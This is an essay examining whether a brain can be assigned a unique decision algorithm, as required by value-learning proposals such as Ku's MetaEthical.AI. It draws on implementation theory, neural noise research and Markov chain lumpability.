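# Neural noise, degeneracy and multiple realizability: can a brain be assigned one decision algorithm?

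## Reading values from a brain's algorithm, and why uniqueness matters

A decision algorithm is a formal procedure, with states for beliefs and states for preferences, that turns inputs into choices. Cognitive science often treats the brain as running such procedures, and some proposals for giving an artificial intelligence human values would find the algorithm a person's brain runs, read off its preferences, and make those the machine's goal. This works only if there is a fact about which algorithm the brain runs, and that fact is hard to determine for three reasons. Neural activity is noisy, meaning that it varies in ways neither the inputs nor the modelled state of the brain explains. Structurally different circuits can perform the same function, which biologists call degeneracy. One mental or computational kind can also have many physical realizers, which philosophers call multiple realizability,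 and these realizers may differ between species or within a single brain from one month to the next.

### Ku's proposal

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an unusually explicit proposal of this type. Ku released it in 2019 as commented code and then summarized it in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019). The proposal assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The procedure extracts a decision algorithm from each brain, then derives a rational utility function from that algorithm. This is roughly the utility function the algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own standards and nothing else distorted its values. In the full version, this step aggregates over simulated continuations of the person. A social welfare function then combines everyone's utility functions into one goal for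 the AI.

Nobody could run this, but the idealization is useful because it removes our ignorance of the physical facts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) opens with a similar thought experiment, in which scientists can record and manipulate neural activity without limit, and notes that many have argued good explanations of thought would still be far off. The worry is sharper for Ku's project, because if two algorithms fit a brain whose physical facts are all known, a better scanner won't help us choose between them.

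Ku defines a brain's decision algorithm as the one that best satisfies these criteria:

- There must be an implementation mapping, a function that assigns each physical state of the brain to a state of the algorithm, under which two routes from a brain state to a decision event always give the same result.
- The algorithm must achieve a high rate of compression of the brain's transition function, the rule that takes each brain state to the next.
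- It must be probabilistically coherent, so that its degrees of belief fit together and also fit the causal models that it represents.
- It must be instrumentally rational, choosing what serves its utility function. Ku applies this to higher-order utility functions too, which rank ways of valuing and deciding.
- It must be ambitious, in Ku's word: it should explain as much as possible.

In the comments under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku describes the approach as combining David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. The intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires.

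### The agreement condition

The requirement that two routes agree is what ties the algorithm to the brain's workings, as opposed to the brain's behavior alone. Write b for a brain state, T for the brain's transition function, A for the algorithm's transition function and f for the implementation mapping. The condition is then

f(T(b)) = A(f(b)) for every brain state b.

The left side lets the brain take a step and translates the result. The right side translates first and lets the algorithm take the step. A brain exactly implements an algorithm when the equation holds without exception. (A fuller version adds inputs and outputs on both sides.)

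Suppose an algorithm A alternates between two states, so that A(Hungry) = Sated and A(Sated) = Hungry. The toy brain has four physical states and cycles through them in the order b1, b3, b2, b4. Let f map b1 and b2 to Hungry, and b3 and b4 to Sated. If the brain starts at b1, it moves to b3, which f maps to Sated. If we instead apply f to b1 first, we get Hungry, and the algorithm moves from Hungry to Sated. The two results also match for the other three starting states. Now suppose b2 leads to b1 instead of b4. Starting from b2, the brain moves to a state that f maps to Hungry, but the algorithm moves from Hungry to Sated. Because of this one mismatch, the brain no longer implements the algorithm exactly.

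The same toy example shows that several different mappings satisfy the equation. It still holds everywhere if the labels are swapped, so that b1 and b2 count as Sated. It also holds if f sends all four brain states to a one-state algorithm that never does anything, or if f is the identity, which makes the "algorithm" just the brain's own physics under another name. Ku's other criteria deal with the last two cases but not with the swapped labels. The one-state algorithm explains nothing, and the identity mapping compresses nothing. With the swapped labels, the problem is that a state presumably counts as hunger because of its connection to food and to eating, which the equation doesn't include.

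### Why philosophers added conditions to bare mappings

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mappings of this kind are almost always available. He was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) reconstructs his argument. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose one alternates between two states, X and Y, and we observe a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it, so the seven one-minute stretches correspond to seven distinct physical states, s1 to s7. We can define a physical state x as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state y as "s2 or s4 or s6". If we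 map x to X and y to Y, the rock goes through XYXYXYX, which is the sequence the automaton's rule produces.

The argument did not depend on the rock or on the choice of automaton, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. Applied to values, this conclusion would be absurd, because the same rock would implement some automata whose states a theorist labels as wanting tea and others whose states the theorist labels as wanting coffee.

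Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only one run of the automaton. Implementation requires that if the system were in a state that maps to X, however it got there, it would move to a state that maps to Y. The rock fails this test because slightly different weather at 12:03 might have sent it to a state that does not map to Y. It also fails because an automaton usually has states that do not occur in a given seven minutes, and Putnam's construction gives those states no physical counterpart.

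Chalmers goes on to prove that counterfactual conditions alone are also easy to satisfy. Suppose a system has a clock, a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever the environment does, and a dial, a part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone sets it to. Each dial position starts a separate reliable sequence, and there are enough sequences to supply physical counterparts for every state of any inputless automaton. Adding inputs and outputs to the automaton rules out some of these implementations, but fewer than one would hope. Suppose one machine prints zero for every number, and another tests whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a distinct record of every sequence of inputs, it meets the formal conditions for implementing the second.

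If that last result carried over to people, anyone with the right behavior and a complete enough memory of past inputs would implement every automaton consistent with that behavior. Examining the person's brain would then teach us nothing about their values that we couldn't learn from watching what they do.

Chalmers's remedy is to give the states internal structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a vector of components, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], and each component has its own rule for how its next value depends on the current vector and inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct physical region and every transition holds counterfactually, including for combinations of component values that never occur. All but one of the tricks that use memory now fail, because new combinations of component values must also produce the right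 successor states. The remaining trick requires every component to store the previous values of all the others. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps, which rules out a rock.

The demand for distinct regions, however, looks too strict for brains. Chalmers suspected this, citing computers with virtual memory, in which one component of a computation moves around the hardware. Geiger and colleagues discuss a more pressing case, a neural network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects exhibit the same relation (the objects match in both pairs or differ in both). The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two verdicts. Researchers could not find this algorithm by assigning sets of individual units to its variables. They did find it after rotating the space of the units'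 joint activity, so the verdicts were spread across overlapping sets of units. To test the match, they intervened on the network, let it continue running, and checked that the translated result matched the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. This test is stricter than watching the network run, and is a present-day form of Chalmers's counterfactual condition.

Some translation therefore has to be allowed before the mapping, but it is unclear how much. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mappings can be arbitrarily complex. This is the same problem Putnam raised with his rock, and it remains even when the mapping must hold under interventions. Rotations allow little flexibility, but arbitrary functions allow so much that the mapping becomes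 uninformative, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled limit between the two. Anyone looking for a decision algorithm in a brain faces the same problem, since there is little reason to expect a preference to occupy its own distinct region.

### Many circuits for one algorithm, many algorithms for one brain

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, names two relations between brains and algorithms that are easy to confuse. Downward multiple realizability means that many physical systems can implement one formalism. Upward multiple realizability means that one physical system can implement many formalisms, and only this relation threatens Ku's project.

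The downward relation is not a problem in itself. A pocket calculator and a phone can add by the same procedure with different parts, and there is still a fact about how each one adds. If two people's brains realize the same decision algorithm in different tissue, a method that reads values from algorithms should assign them the same values, as we would want. Degeneracy alone therefore does not refute the proposal.

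Uniqueness can fail in the upward relation even when rocks are ruled out. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) describes a device that receives two voltages and emits one. It emits a high voltage when both inputs are high, a low voltage when both are low, and a medium voltage in all other cases. If only high voltages count as 1, the device is an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If medium voltages also count as 1, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Both descriptions are true of the same voltages at the same moment, both satisfy Chalmers's conditions, and neither grouping is gerrymandered. Shagrir then combines this device with a second one into a circuit that adds two binary digits under one grouping and consists of two OR gates under the other.

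Suppose one input registers that a meal is cheap, the other that it is tasty, and the output is a readiness to order it. The diner requires both qualities on the AND reading, but at least one on the OR reading. For a single gate, the output's link to action can resolve the ambiguity. If only a high output moves the diner's hand, only the AND reading gives a consistent truth table. One might hope that a brain's connections to muscles and senses would settle how to read everything further inside in the same way.

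Evidence from small artificial networks gives reason to doubt that a brain's algorithm is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. With the behavior held fixed, they found several algorithms that aligned causally with the same network, and single algorithms that aligned with different parts of it. The result does not transfer directly to brains, because the networks were tiny and the study did not apply anything like Ku's demands for rationality and ambition. But it does show that anchoring the inputs and outputs need not determine the algorithm between them, where preferences would be found.

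Chalmers accepted from the start that a brain probably implements many automata, depending on the part and the level of detail under study. Much of this multiplicity is harmless, because a coarse and a fine description of someone choosing lunch may attribute the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes two ways to respond to a system that satisfies indefinitely many computational descriptions. One is to accept that it performs all of those computations, and the other is to find grounds for privileging one. Ku's criteria of compression, coherence, rationality and ambition are best understood as an attempt at the second, applied to the candidates that the agreement condition supplies.

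### The argument to test

The case against reading values from a brain's algorithm can now be stated in three premises.

1. The decision algorithm that a person's brain implements fixes what that person values.
2. It can do this only if the brain implements one such algorithm, or several that agree on the person's values.
3. Noise and degeneracy leave several algorithms that do not agree.

Proposals like Ku's depend on premise 1. If premises 2 and 3 are true, premise 1 is false of human brains, and an AI that followed Ku's procedure would either return no answer or pick one arbitrarily.

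Some critics would reject premise 1 before noise or degeneracy comes up. Schweizer holds that computational descriptions of physical systems rest on human interests and conventions. If so, there is no fact about the brain's algorithm that could fix anything. A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk similarly argued that preferences are in our model of the human. Ku answered that physical states really are beliefs or desires when they play the right role. That is a reasonable reply for a functionalist, but it assumes that the roles can be picked out, and in Shagrir's gate one state plays two roles at once. Ku also calls an attribution of content a better explanation. A harder question, raised later in the same discussion, is who it is better for, since a being that could predict every neuron from physics would have no need to mention wants.

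Premise 2 is rightly weaker than a demand for strict uniqueness. Two algorithms are value-equivalent if they attribute the same preferences, apart from the choice of utility scale, and a brain that implemented fifty value-equivalent algorithms would not be a problem for Ku. The number of rival algorithms doesn't show how often they are value-equivalent, so we can conclude nothing from a long list of rivals until someone has compared the preferences they attribute.

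The biological obstacles bear on premise 3 differently. Degeneracy supports it only where the different circuits carry out different procedures, or where their presence in one brain makes several mappings equally good. If the neurons behind a function change, the mapping f must also change over time, and a theorist who may redraw f at every moment regains some of the freedom Putnam used in his argument about the rock. Loosening the agreement condition to allow near misses may admit more rivals, while preferring compact algorithms may exclude some. Noise raises a prior problem. The equation f(T(b)) = A(f(b)) assumes that each brain state has a single successor. If the same state can lead to different successors on different occasions, the brain may not exactly implement any interesting algorithm.

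## Neural noise and the failure of exact mappings

If any part of the brain's machinery works by chance, a brain state has more than one possible successor, and much of that machinery appears to work by chance at the scale of single molecules. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a thin fibre, the axon, to the synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a chemical signal to the next. Randomness enters both along the axon and at the synapse.

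### From ion channels to synapses

A spike depends on ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that open to let charged atoms through. O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014) explain in *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* that thermal agitation flips each channel between open and closed shapes. The voltage across the membrane changes the odds of a flip but doesn't fix when it happens. In a cell body, the flips of large numbers of channels average out, and the resulting voltage fluctuations were below 0.3 millivolts in recordings from cultured neurons.

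Thin axons have fewer channels, so the random behavior of individual channels averages out less. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, sent the same input down a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide 60 times, changing only the random behavior of the channels. The standard deviation of spike times was 0.38 milliseconds where the spikes began and about 0.6 milliseconds two millimetres further on. Spontaneous spikes appeared about once a second. Fewer than 1% of spikes failed to arrive, so channel noise mostly affects the timing of messages. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

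A spike arriving at a synapse often fails to trigger the release of a packet of neurotransmitter. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put the probability of release at 0.2 to 0.8 for synapses in the central nervous system, and towards the low end of that range in living animals. If ten spikes reach a cell at about the same time, typically between two and eight of them cause a release, but any number from zero to ten is possible. The response to each release also varies, because packets differ in their contents and the receptors on the receiving cell bind transmitter by chance.

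Rodent figures may exaggerate how unreliable synapses are in people. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that, at one type of connection between cortical neurons, each zone that releases transmitter has about six release sites in humans and about 1.6 in rats. If each site released independently with probability 0.2, at least one of six sites would release on 74% of spikes, compared with 20% for one site and 36% for two. The human synapse would be much more reliable, but would still release no transmitter on about a quarter of spikes.

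### Rewinding a simulated cortex

Whether random events this small cancel out depends on the network. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the cortex of living rats and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the cells it connects to. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus, which is around ten times the channel noise in a cell body.

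In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) reran a simulated piece of cortex from the same starting state, which nobody can do with a living one. They simulated a small block of rat cortex that handles touch, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, each of which releases transmitter at random. They saved 40 complete states of the simulation and resumed it twice from each, with different random numbers.

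Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference between a neuron's voltages in the two runs had passed half the average difference between unrelated runs. The time constant, roughly the time similarity takes to fall to 37% of its starting value, was 22.7 milliseconds on this measure and 11.5 milliseconds when the team measured the correlation between the voltages. The two runs remained slightly more similar than unrelated runs for about 400 milliseconds.

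Nolte and colleagues then switched the sources of noise on and off. Synaptic failures alone made the runs diverge almost as fast as all the noise together, while ion-channel noise alone did so much more slowly. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* (Kuriscak, Marsalek and colleagues, 2012) also ranked transmitter release as the most influential source, in a detailed model of a single hippocampal neuron. With every random draw in the circuit fixed, one extra spike in one neuron still made the whole circuit's activity diverge, though more slowly. So did a tiny pulse of current that shifted the spikes of only about a hundred neurons, mostly by less than 0.05 milliseconds. This sensitivity to small differences makes the circuit chaotic. When Nolte's team instead fed each neuron a fixed recording of its inputs, so that the network couldn't react, an extra spike caused only a small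 disturbance that soon died away. Synapses supply most of the initial differences, and the circuit's recurrent connections, which loop activity back into it, amplify them.

The same circuit can also respond reliably. The researchers drove the model with spike trains recorded during whisker movements from the rat thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Neurons then repeated their spike times more consistently from trial to trial, and a small group did so almost perfectly. This happened even though thalamic inputs made up only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4, the cortical layer that receives most of them, and less in deeper layers. Most of the gain in reliability came from the recurrent connections, which therefore amplify signals as well as noise. When the researchers replaced the recurrent input with a recording of spontaneous activity, the gain disappeared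 except in cells close to the thalamic synapses.

This reliability has limits. Two runs resumed from the same state during the stimulus still drifted apart about as fast as before, until they were only as similar as any two trials with that stimulus. The simulation also used identical thalamic spikes on every trial. Real thalamic spikes always vary between trials, so the simulation gives an upper bound on how reliable such responses can be.

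### Recordings from awake mice

The strongest evidence for low noise in the cortex comes from an experiment on touch. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues trained 21 mice to locate a pole with a single whisker. They filmed the whisker at a thousand frames per second and recorded from 31 neurons in the patch of layer 4 that receives its signals. They measured variability with the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. It equals 1 if spikes occur independently at a constant average rate.

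The Fano factor averaged 6.57 over the whole period when the pole was within reach. It fell to 1.37 when the researchers counted spikes in 38-millisecond windows after each touch, to 0.73 in 10-millisecond windows, and to 0.54 when they also compared only touches of similar speed and force. Randomly placed 38-millisecond windows already gave 1.59, so most of the fall came from counting over shorter periods rather than from controlling for whisker movement.

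Hires and colleagues describe the responses as almost noiseless because many cells came close to the lowest Fano factor mathematically possible. That minimum is above zero because spikes come in whole numbers. A neuron that averages 0.7 spikes per touch has a minimum Fano factor of 0.3, which it reaches by firing once on 70% of touches and not at all on the rest, the same statistics as a biased coin. A neuron can therefore be as regular as its average rate allows even when we can't predict from the measured touch whether it will fire.

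Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, tested amplification directly by adding spikes to single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. They aimed patterned laser light at one light-sensitive neuron at a time for 100 milliseconds, roughly 100 to 150 times per neuron, while imaging 100 to 300 of its neighbors. Their main analysis covers 54 target neurons in six mice. In the 132 milliseconds after the light came on, about 15% of the neighbors fired more than before, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance, and fewer than 1% fired less. Earlier studies had estimated that a spike influences under 1% of nearby neurons and that the local effect is mostly inhibitory, so the size of the effect remains in dispute.

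A classifier could tell from the neighbors' activity which of up to ten neurons the light had hit with about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 10% to 25%. This worked only around the time of the stimulation, and the neighbors' overall variability did not change. A few spikes therefore have widespread effects that soon become undetectable. The experiment can't show whether the cortex took a different path on any given trial, as the simulated cortex did, because nobody knows what it would have done on that trial without the added spikes.

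### Why an exact mapping fails

Suppose a brain state b can lead to either of two successors, and the implementation mapping f assigns one of them to Hungry and the other to Sated. A deterministic algorithm has only one successor for f(b), so the brain will sometimes enter a state that f does not map to that successor. Exact implementation allows no exceptions, so f fails to be exact.

Noise doesn't always break the equation, which still holds if f puts every possible successor of b in the same group. For example, a spike that arrives half a millisecond late makes no difference to a mapping that ignores such delays. The equation fails only when noise can change which group the next brain state falls in.

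Even if noise rarely pushes the brain across a boundary between states, it will probably do so at least once over many steps. Suppose the algorithm says that someone who wants tea goes on wanting it until they drink some, and the brain keeps the corresponding state with probability 0.9 per step. If the steps are independent, the brain follows the rule for 20 steps with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the probability per step is 0.99, the brain follows the rule for 20 steps in 82% of runs, but for 1,000 steps in only about 0.004%. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes, and people's preferences last much longer than that.

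Some measured brain states have persistence probabilities in this range. Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, fitted a statistical model to electrical rhythms in the visual cortex of 25 mice watching a film. They found three states, each of which persisted with probability 0.94 to 0.99 per step and lasted about 1.5 seconds on average. These states track arousal and movement, not beliefs or preferences, and the model assumes that switching is random, so the figures only indicate how stable a coarse brain state can be.

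If noise can eventually move the brain from any group of states to any other, a theorist can keep noise from crossing group boundaries only by redrawing f to put all the states in one group. The result is again the trivial one-state algorithm, which attributes no preferences to anyone.

### Chance or hidden state

A defender of exact implementation can deny that the brain is random. Some of the apparent noise may disappear once the model includes more of the brain's state. The whisker work partly supports this, since matching touches by speed and force reduced the variability. In layer 5 of the same cortex, only 24% of spikes were tied to touch, compared with 71% in layer 4. Hires and colleagues suggest that the remaining spikes may prove orderly once someone can monitor all the inputs to those cells.

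Irregular spiking is also poor evidence of chance. In the model network of *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow deterministic rules, yet their spike trains look random and differ from trial to trial, even without external noise.

Accounting for the variation is difficult because its sources change quickly. Akella and colleagues divided the variability in mouse visual cortex among the film, the animal's behavior and its internal state, and found that the dominant factor switched within seconds. Findings in mice may also not carry over to primates. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* reports that body and face movements in macaques explained very little of the variability in early visual areas once the researchers had accounted for what reached the retina. These findings do not show that the unexplained variability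 is due to chance. But thermal agitation acts on every channel and synapse, and if it too is deterministic, the hidden state includes the motions of individual molecules.

Even if all neural noise is hidden state, exact implementation still fails for most mappings anyone would care about, as the simulated cortex shows. Its randomness comes from about 72 million number generators, two for each synapse. If we count the generators as part of the state, every state has exactly one successor. But a mapping that labels states "wants tea" will group together states whose generators are about to produce different numbers. Some of these states lead to more wanting and some do not, so knowing that the system wants tea does not tell us which state comes next.

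The theorist could split the group into "wants tea and is about to go on wanting it" and "wants tea and is about to stop". The same problem would recur one step later and require another split. Because the circuit is chaotic, a single spike among 31,346 neurons may determine which group a state belongs to. Repeated splitting would produce an algorithm nearly as complicated as the tissue, which would fail Ku's compression criterion. It would also sort brain states by what they will do later, much as Putnam sorted the states of his rock to fit a sequence he already had.

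Hidden state would make an exact mapping possible if it consisted of a few variables that belong in the algorithm anyway. For example, if people stop wanting tea only when their thirst drops below some level, adding thirst to the algorithm corrects the rule. Noise in transmitter release can't be reduced to a few variables like this, because it comes from millions of separate events. London and colleagues argue that the variation it contributes to carries no information.

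### Averaging over many neurons

One could also defend exact mappings by arguing that neural noise exists but never affects decisions, because the brain pools the activity of many cells. If N neurons each vary independently with standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√N, so averaging a thousand neurons would reduce the noise to about 3% of its original size. If a mapping used only such averages, noise might never move the brain across a boundary.

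*A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (Sriram, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that, near the limit of what mice can see, single neurons in the visual cortex respond too unreliably to indicate the orientation of a pattern, but combining neurons quickly improves performance. Hires and colleagues calculated that a pool of 15 layer 4 neurons, out of roughly 1,600 in the patch, could detect 95% of touches within 10 milliseconds. The effect of noise depends on its direction as well as its size. Experiments described in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* found that the largest fluctuations in mouse visual cortex lie almost at right angles to the differences between stimuli, so these fluctuations change the overall pattern of activity a great deal but hardly affect which stimulus it indicates.

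The formula σ/√N assumes that the neurons vary independently, and *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* makes the point that correlations between cells undermine this kind of averaging. If every pair of neurons has correlation c, the variance of the average is

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × c].

As N grows, this variance approaches cσ² rather than zero. During ongoing activity, Ribeiro and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.05 between their target neurons and other cells. With c = 0.05, the standard deviation of the noise never falls below about 22% of its single-neuron value, however many neurons contribute. How much this impairs decisions depends on whether the shared noise lies in a direction that decisions use. Hires and colleagues built their pool from neurons recorded one at a time, so their 95% figure doesn't account for correlated noise.

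Averaging over time can't always compensate for neural noise. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* found that mice could tell stimuli apart using 40 to 80 milliseconds of cortical activity, during which most of the informative neurons fired once or not at all. Behavior can also depend on very few cells. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues, 2020) used light to activate chosen neurons and found that mice could detect activity in about 14 cortical neurons, and that their performance levelled off at about 37. Within this range, a difference of a few neurons can change what the animal does.

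Even very good averaging leaves some chance of error, and exact implementation allows none. If pooling raised the probability that "wants tea" persists from 0.9 to 0.999 per step, the rule would still hold for 1,000 consecutive steps in only 37% of runs. Errors would also cluster where two options are nearly equal, because the pooled signals then differ so little that a small fluctuation can tip the result. Averaging gives good reason to expect that brains follow simple rules most of the time, but that is enough to assign a brain an algorithm only if a standard weaker than exactness can identify one.

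### Noise that does computational work

Noise might also be part of how the brain computes. Rusakov and colleagues describe several ways it could help. Adding noise can sometimes let a weak signal make a neuron fire when it otherwise wouldn't, although making the neuron more excitable works even better in their example. Unreliable neurotransmitter release also saves energy. Earlier calculations they review found that the information transmitted per release peaks at release probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that experiments report. These benefits are for sending signals and don't require any decision to be random.

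Other proposals would build chance into the decision algorithm. In sampling theories, which O'Donnell and van Rossum list among the hypotheses about neural variability, a network represents a probability by how often different patterns of activity occur in it. Someone who thinks a café is 70% likely to be open would have a network that spends 70% of its time in patterns that stand for "open" and 30% in patterns for "closed". A mapping that assigned a belief to each momentary pattern would describe a person who keeps changing their mind, when their belief is steady and uncertain. Rusakov and colleagues discuss a related proposal, in which synapses vary their strength to signal how uncertain that strength is, and say that nobody yet knows whether synapses do this.

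Random behavior can be useful in itself. An animal that always takes the option it currently rates highest never learns whether another has improved, and one that always dodges to the left is easy prey. Rusakov and colleagues cite exploration, birdsong and contests between opponents as cases where variability helps. They also allow that synaptic noise may be an unavoidable biological constraint, which does little harm because chaotic dynamics already add so much variation. Even if variability is beneficial, its source need not be chance, since a chaotic but deterministic circuit could be just as hard for an opponent to predict.

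If noise does play one of these roles, an exact deterministic implementation is the wrong thing to look for. A diner might order their favorite dish nine times in ten and otherwise try something else. The rule "always order the favorite" has only a 12% chance of holding for 20 meals in a row, but the diner isn't malfunctioning when they order another dish. The rule leaves out exploration, and an algorithm that included it would have to assign a probability to each possible next state.

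## Probabilistic implementation: matching the probabilities

An algorithm with such probabilities is stochastic, and a brain probabilistically implements it if the brain's own transition probabilities match the algorithm's exactly. Write P(b, b′) for the probability that the brain moves from state b to state b′ in one step, and Q(S, S′) for the probability that the algorithm moves from S to S′. With f as the implementation mapping, the condition is

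Σ P(b, b′) = Q(f(b), S′) for every brain state b and every algorithm state S′,

where the sum runs over all the brain states b′ that f maps to S′. The left side is the chance that the brain lands anywhere in that group. If every probability is 0 or 1, the condition reduces to the old equation f(T(b)) = A(f(b)), so exact implementation is a special case. The diner who orders a favorite dish nine times in ten now follows the rule instead of breaking it.

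In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which dates from 1993, Chalmers (2012) expected this repair to be easy. He says that "simple changes" to his definitions would cover nondeterministic and probabilistic automata, but doesn't spell them out. For ordinary automata, he requires that a physical state reliably cause the right successor. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, notes that what counts as reliable probably varies with context, but a transition that happens one time in ten isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. Presumably the probability itself has to be reliable, so whenever the brain is in a state that f maps to S, however it got there, its chance of moving to S′ must be Q(S, S′).

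### When a group of states has its own probabilities

A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on its present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when grouping the states of such a chain, known as lumping, produces another Markov chain. Any two states in the same group must have the same total probability of moving into each group. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) states that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and that most groupings fail it.

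Take a toy brain with four states. In a1 and a2 the person wants tea, and in b1 and b2 the person doesn't.

| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| b1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| b2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The rows for a1 and a2 are quite different, but each gives a total probability of 0.1 of moving to the b group. Likewise, b1 and b2 each move to the a group with probability 0.3. The brain therefore exactly implements a two-state algorithm in which wanting tea ends with probability 0.1 per step and begins with probability 0.3.

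Now suppose a2 moves to the b group with probability 0.2. The probability that the group "wants tea" ends now depends on which of its two states the brain is in. Whether the average, 0.15, can be used instead depends on how the brain moves between those states. If a1 and a2 never turn into each other, and the brain is equally likely to start in either, the chance that the want ends is 15% on the first step. If the want has survived ten steps, the brain is probably in the more stable state a1, and the chance has fallen to about 12%. The chance therefore depends on how long the want has lasted, which it does not in the two-state algorithm.

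Suppose instead that noise shuffles the brain between a1 and a2, so that every step ending in the group is equally likely to end in either state. If the two states are also equally likely at the start, the chance stays at 15%, and someone who recorded only the groups would see a perfect two-state chain. But if an experimenter put the brain into a2, the chance on the next step would be 20%. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) distinguishes strong lumpability, which is Kemeny and Snell's test above, from weaker kinds, and the shuffled brain is lumpable only in a weaker sense. Chalmers requires a transition to hold however the system came to be in the state, so the brain would need to be strongly lumpable. Even someone with unlimited recordings of an undisturbed brain could therefore infer an algorithm that the brain doesn't implement.

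People also respond to what they see and hear. The computer scientists Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended the idea to systems with inputs and called it probabilistic bisimulation. A sorting of states into groups is a probabilistic bisimulation if, for every input, any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Without inputs, this is lumping. A decision algorithm also needs outputs, so we also require states in the same group to produce the same action.

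Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* makes a similar philosophical proposal for systems without chance, that two physical states realize the same computational state only if swapping them leaves the system's organization intact. The proposal targets Peter Godfrey-Smith's example of a bucket of water that counts as a vending machine. Each coin someone drops in makes a unique pattern of ripples, and a theorist with a suitable interface can label some patterns "drink" and others "no drink". Swapping two of the bucket's states would change the ripples, and the theorist would have to redo the labels. In the table above, swapping a1 and a2 doesn't change the probability that the want ends, so they pass a probabilistic version of Schiller's test. They would fail it if a2's probability were 0.2.

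Exact lumpings are rare. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* reports that, for any given grouping, the lumpable chains form a null set, so a chain with randomly drawn transition probabilities has zero chance of being lumpable. A brain's transition probabilities aren't drawn at random, and symmetry can force some of them to be equal. If two cells were perfect duplicates, swapping their activity would make no difference downstream. But real neurons are not perfect duplicates, and a2 fails the test at 0.1000001 just as it does at 0.2. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, from a recent exchange among philosophers of mind, argues that physical systems don't literally perform exact mathematical computations, because the automata are idealizations. Moving to probabilities doesn't answer that objection, since an exact equality between two probabilities is as much an idealization as a transition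 that never fails. Unless near-matches count, probabilistic implementation may be almost as hard for a brain as exact implementation.

### The coarsest lumping

The same chain may have several exact lumpings, always including the trivial one-state algorithm and the brain's own physics. Fixing the outputs in advance removes the one-state algorithm whenever the system can produce more than one output. A finite system then has exactly one coarsest lumping that respects its outputs, which is the most encouraging result in this area. Every other lumping that respects the outputs subdivides the groups of the coarsest one.

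This is because any two lumpings that respect the outputs can be merged into another one. The merged grouping puts two states together if a path of states connects them in which each neighboring pair shares a group in at least one of the two lumpings. Each merged group C therefore consists of whole groups from the first lumping, and also of whole groups from the second. Neighbors that share a group in the first lumping have the same probability of entering each of its groups, so they have the same total probability of entering C. The same is true of neighbors that share a group in the second lumping. The probability of entering C is therefore constant along the path, so the merged grouping is also a lumping. It respects the outputs because neighbors on the path always have the same output. A finite system has finitely many such lumpings, so merging all of them gives one that is coarser than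 all the others.

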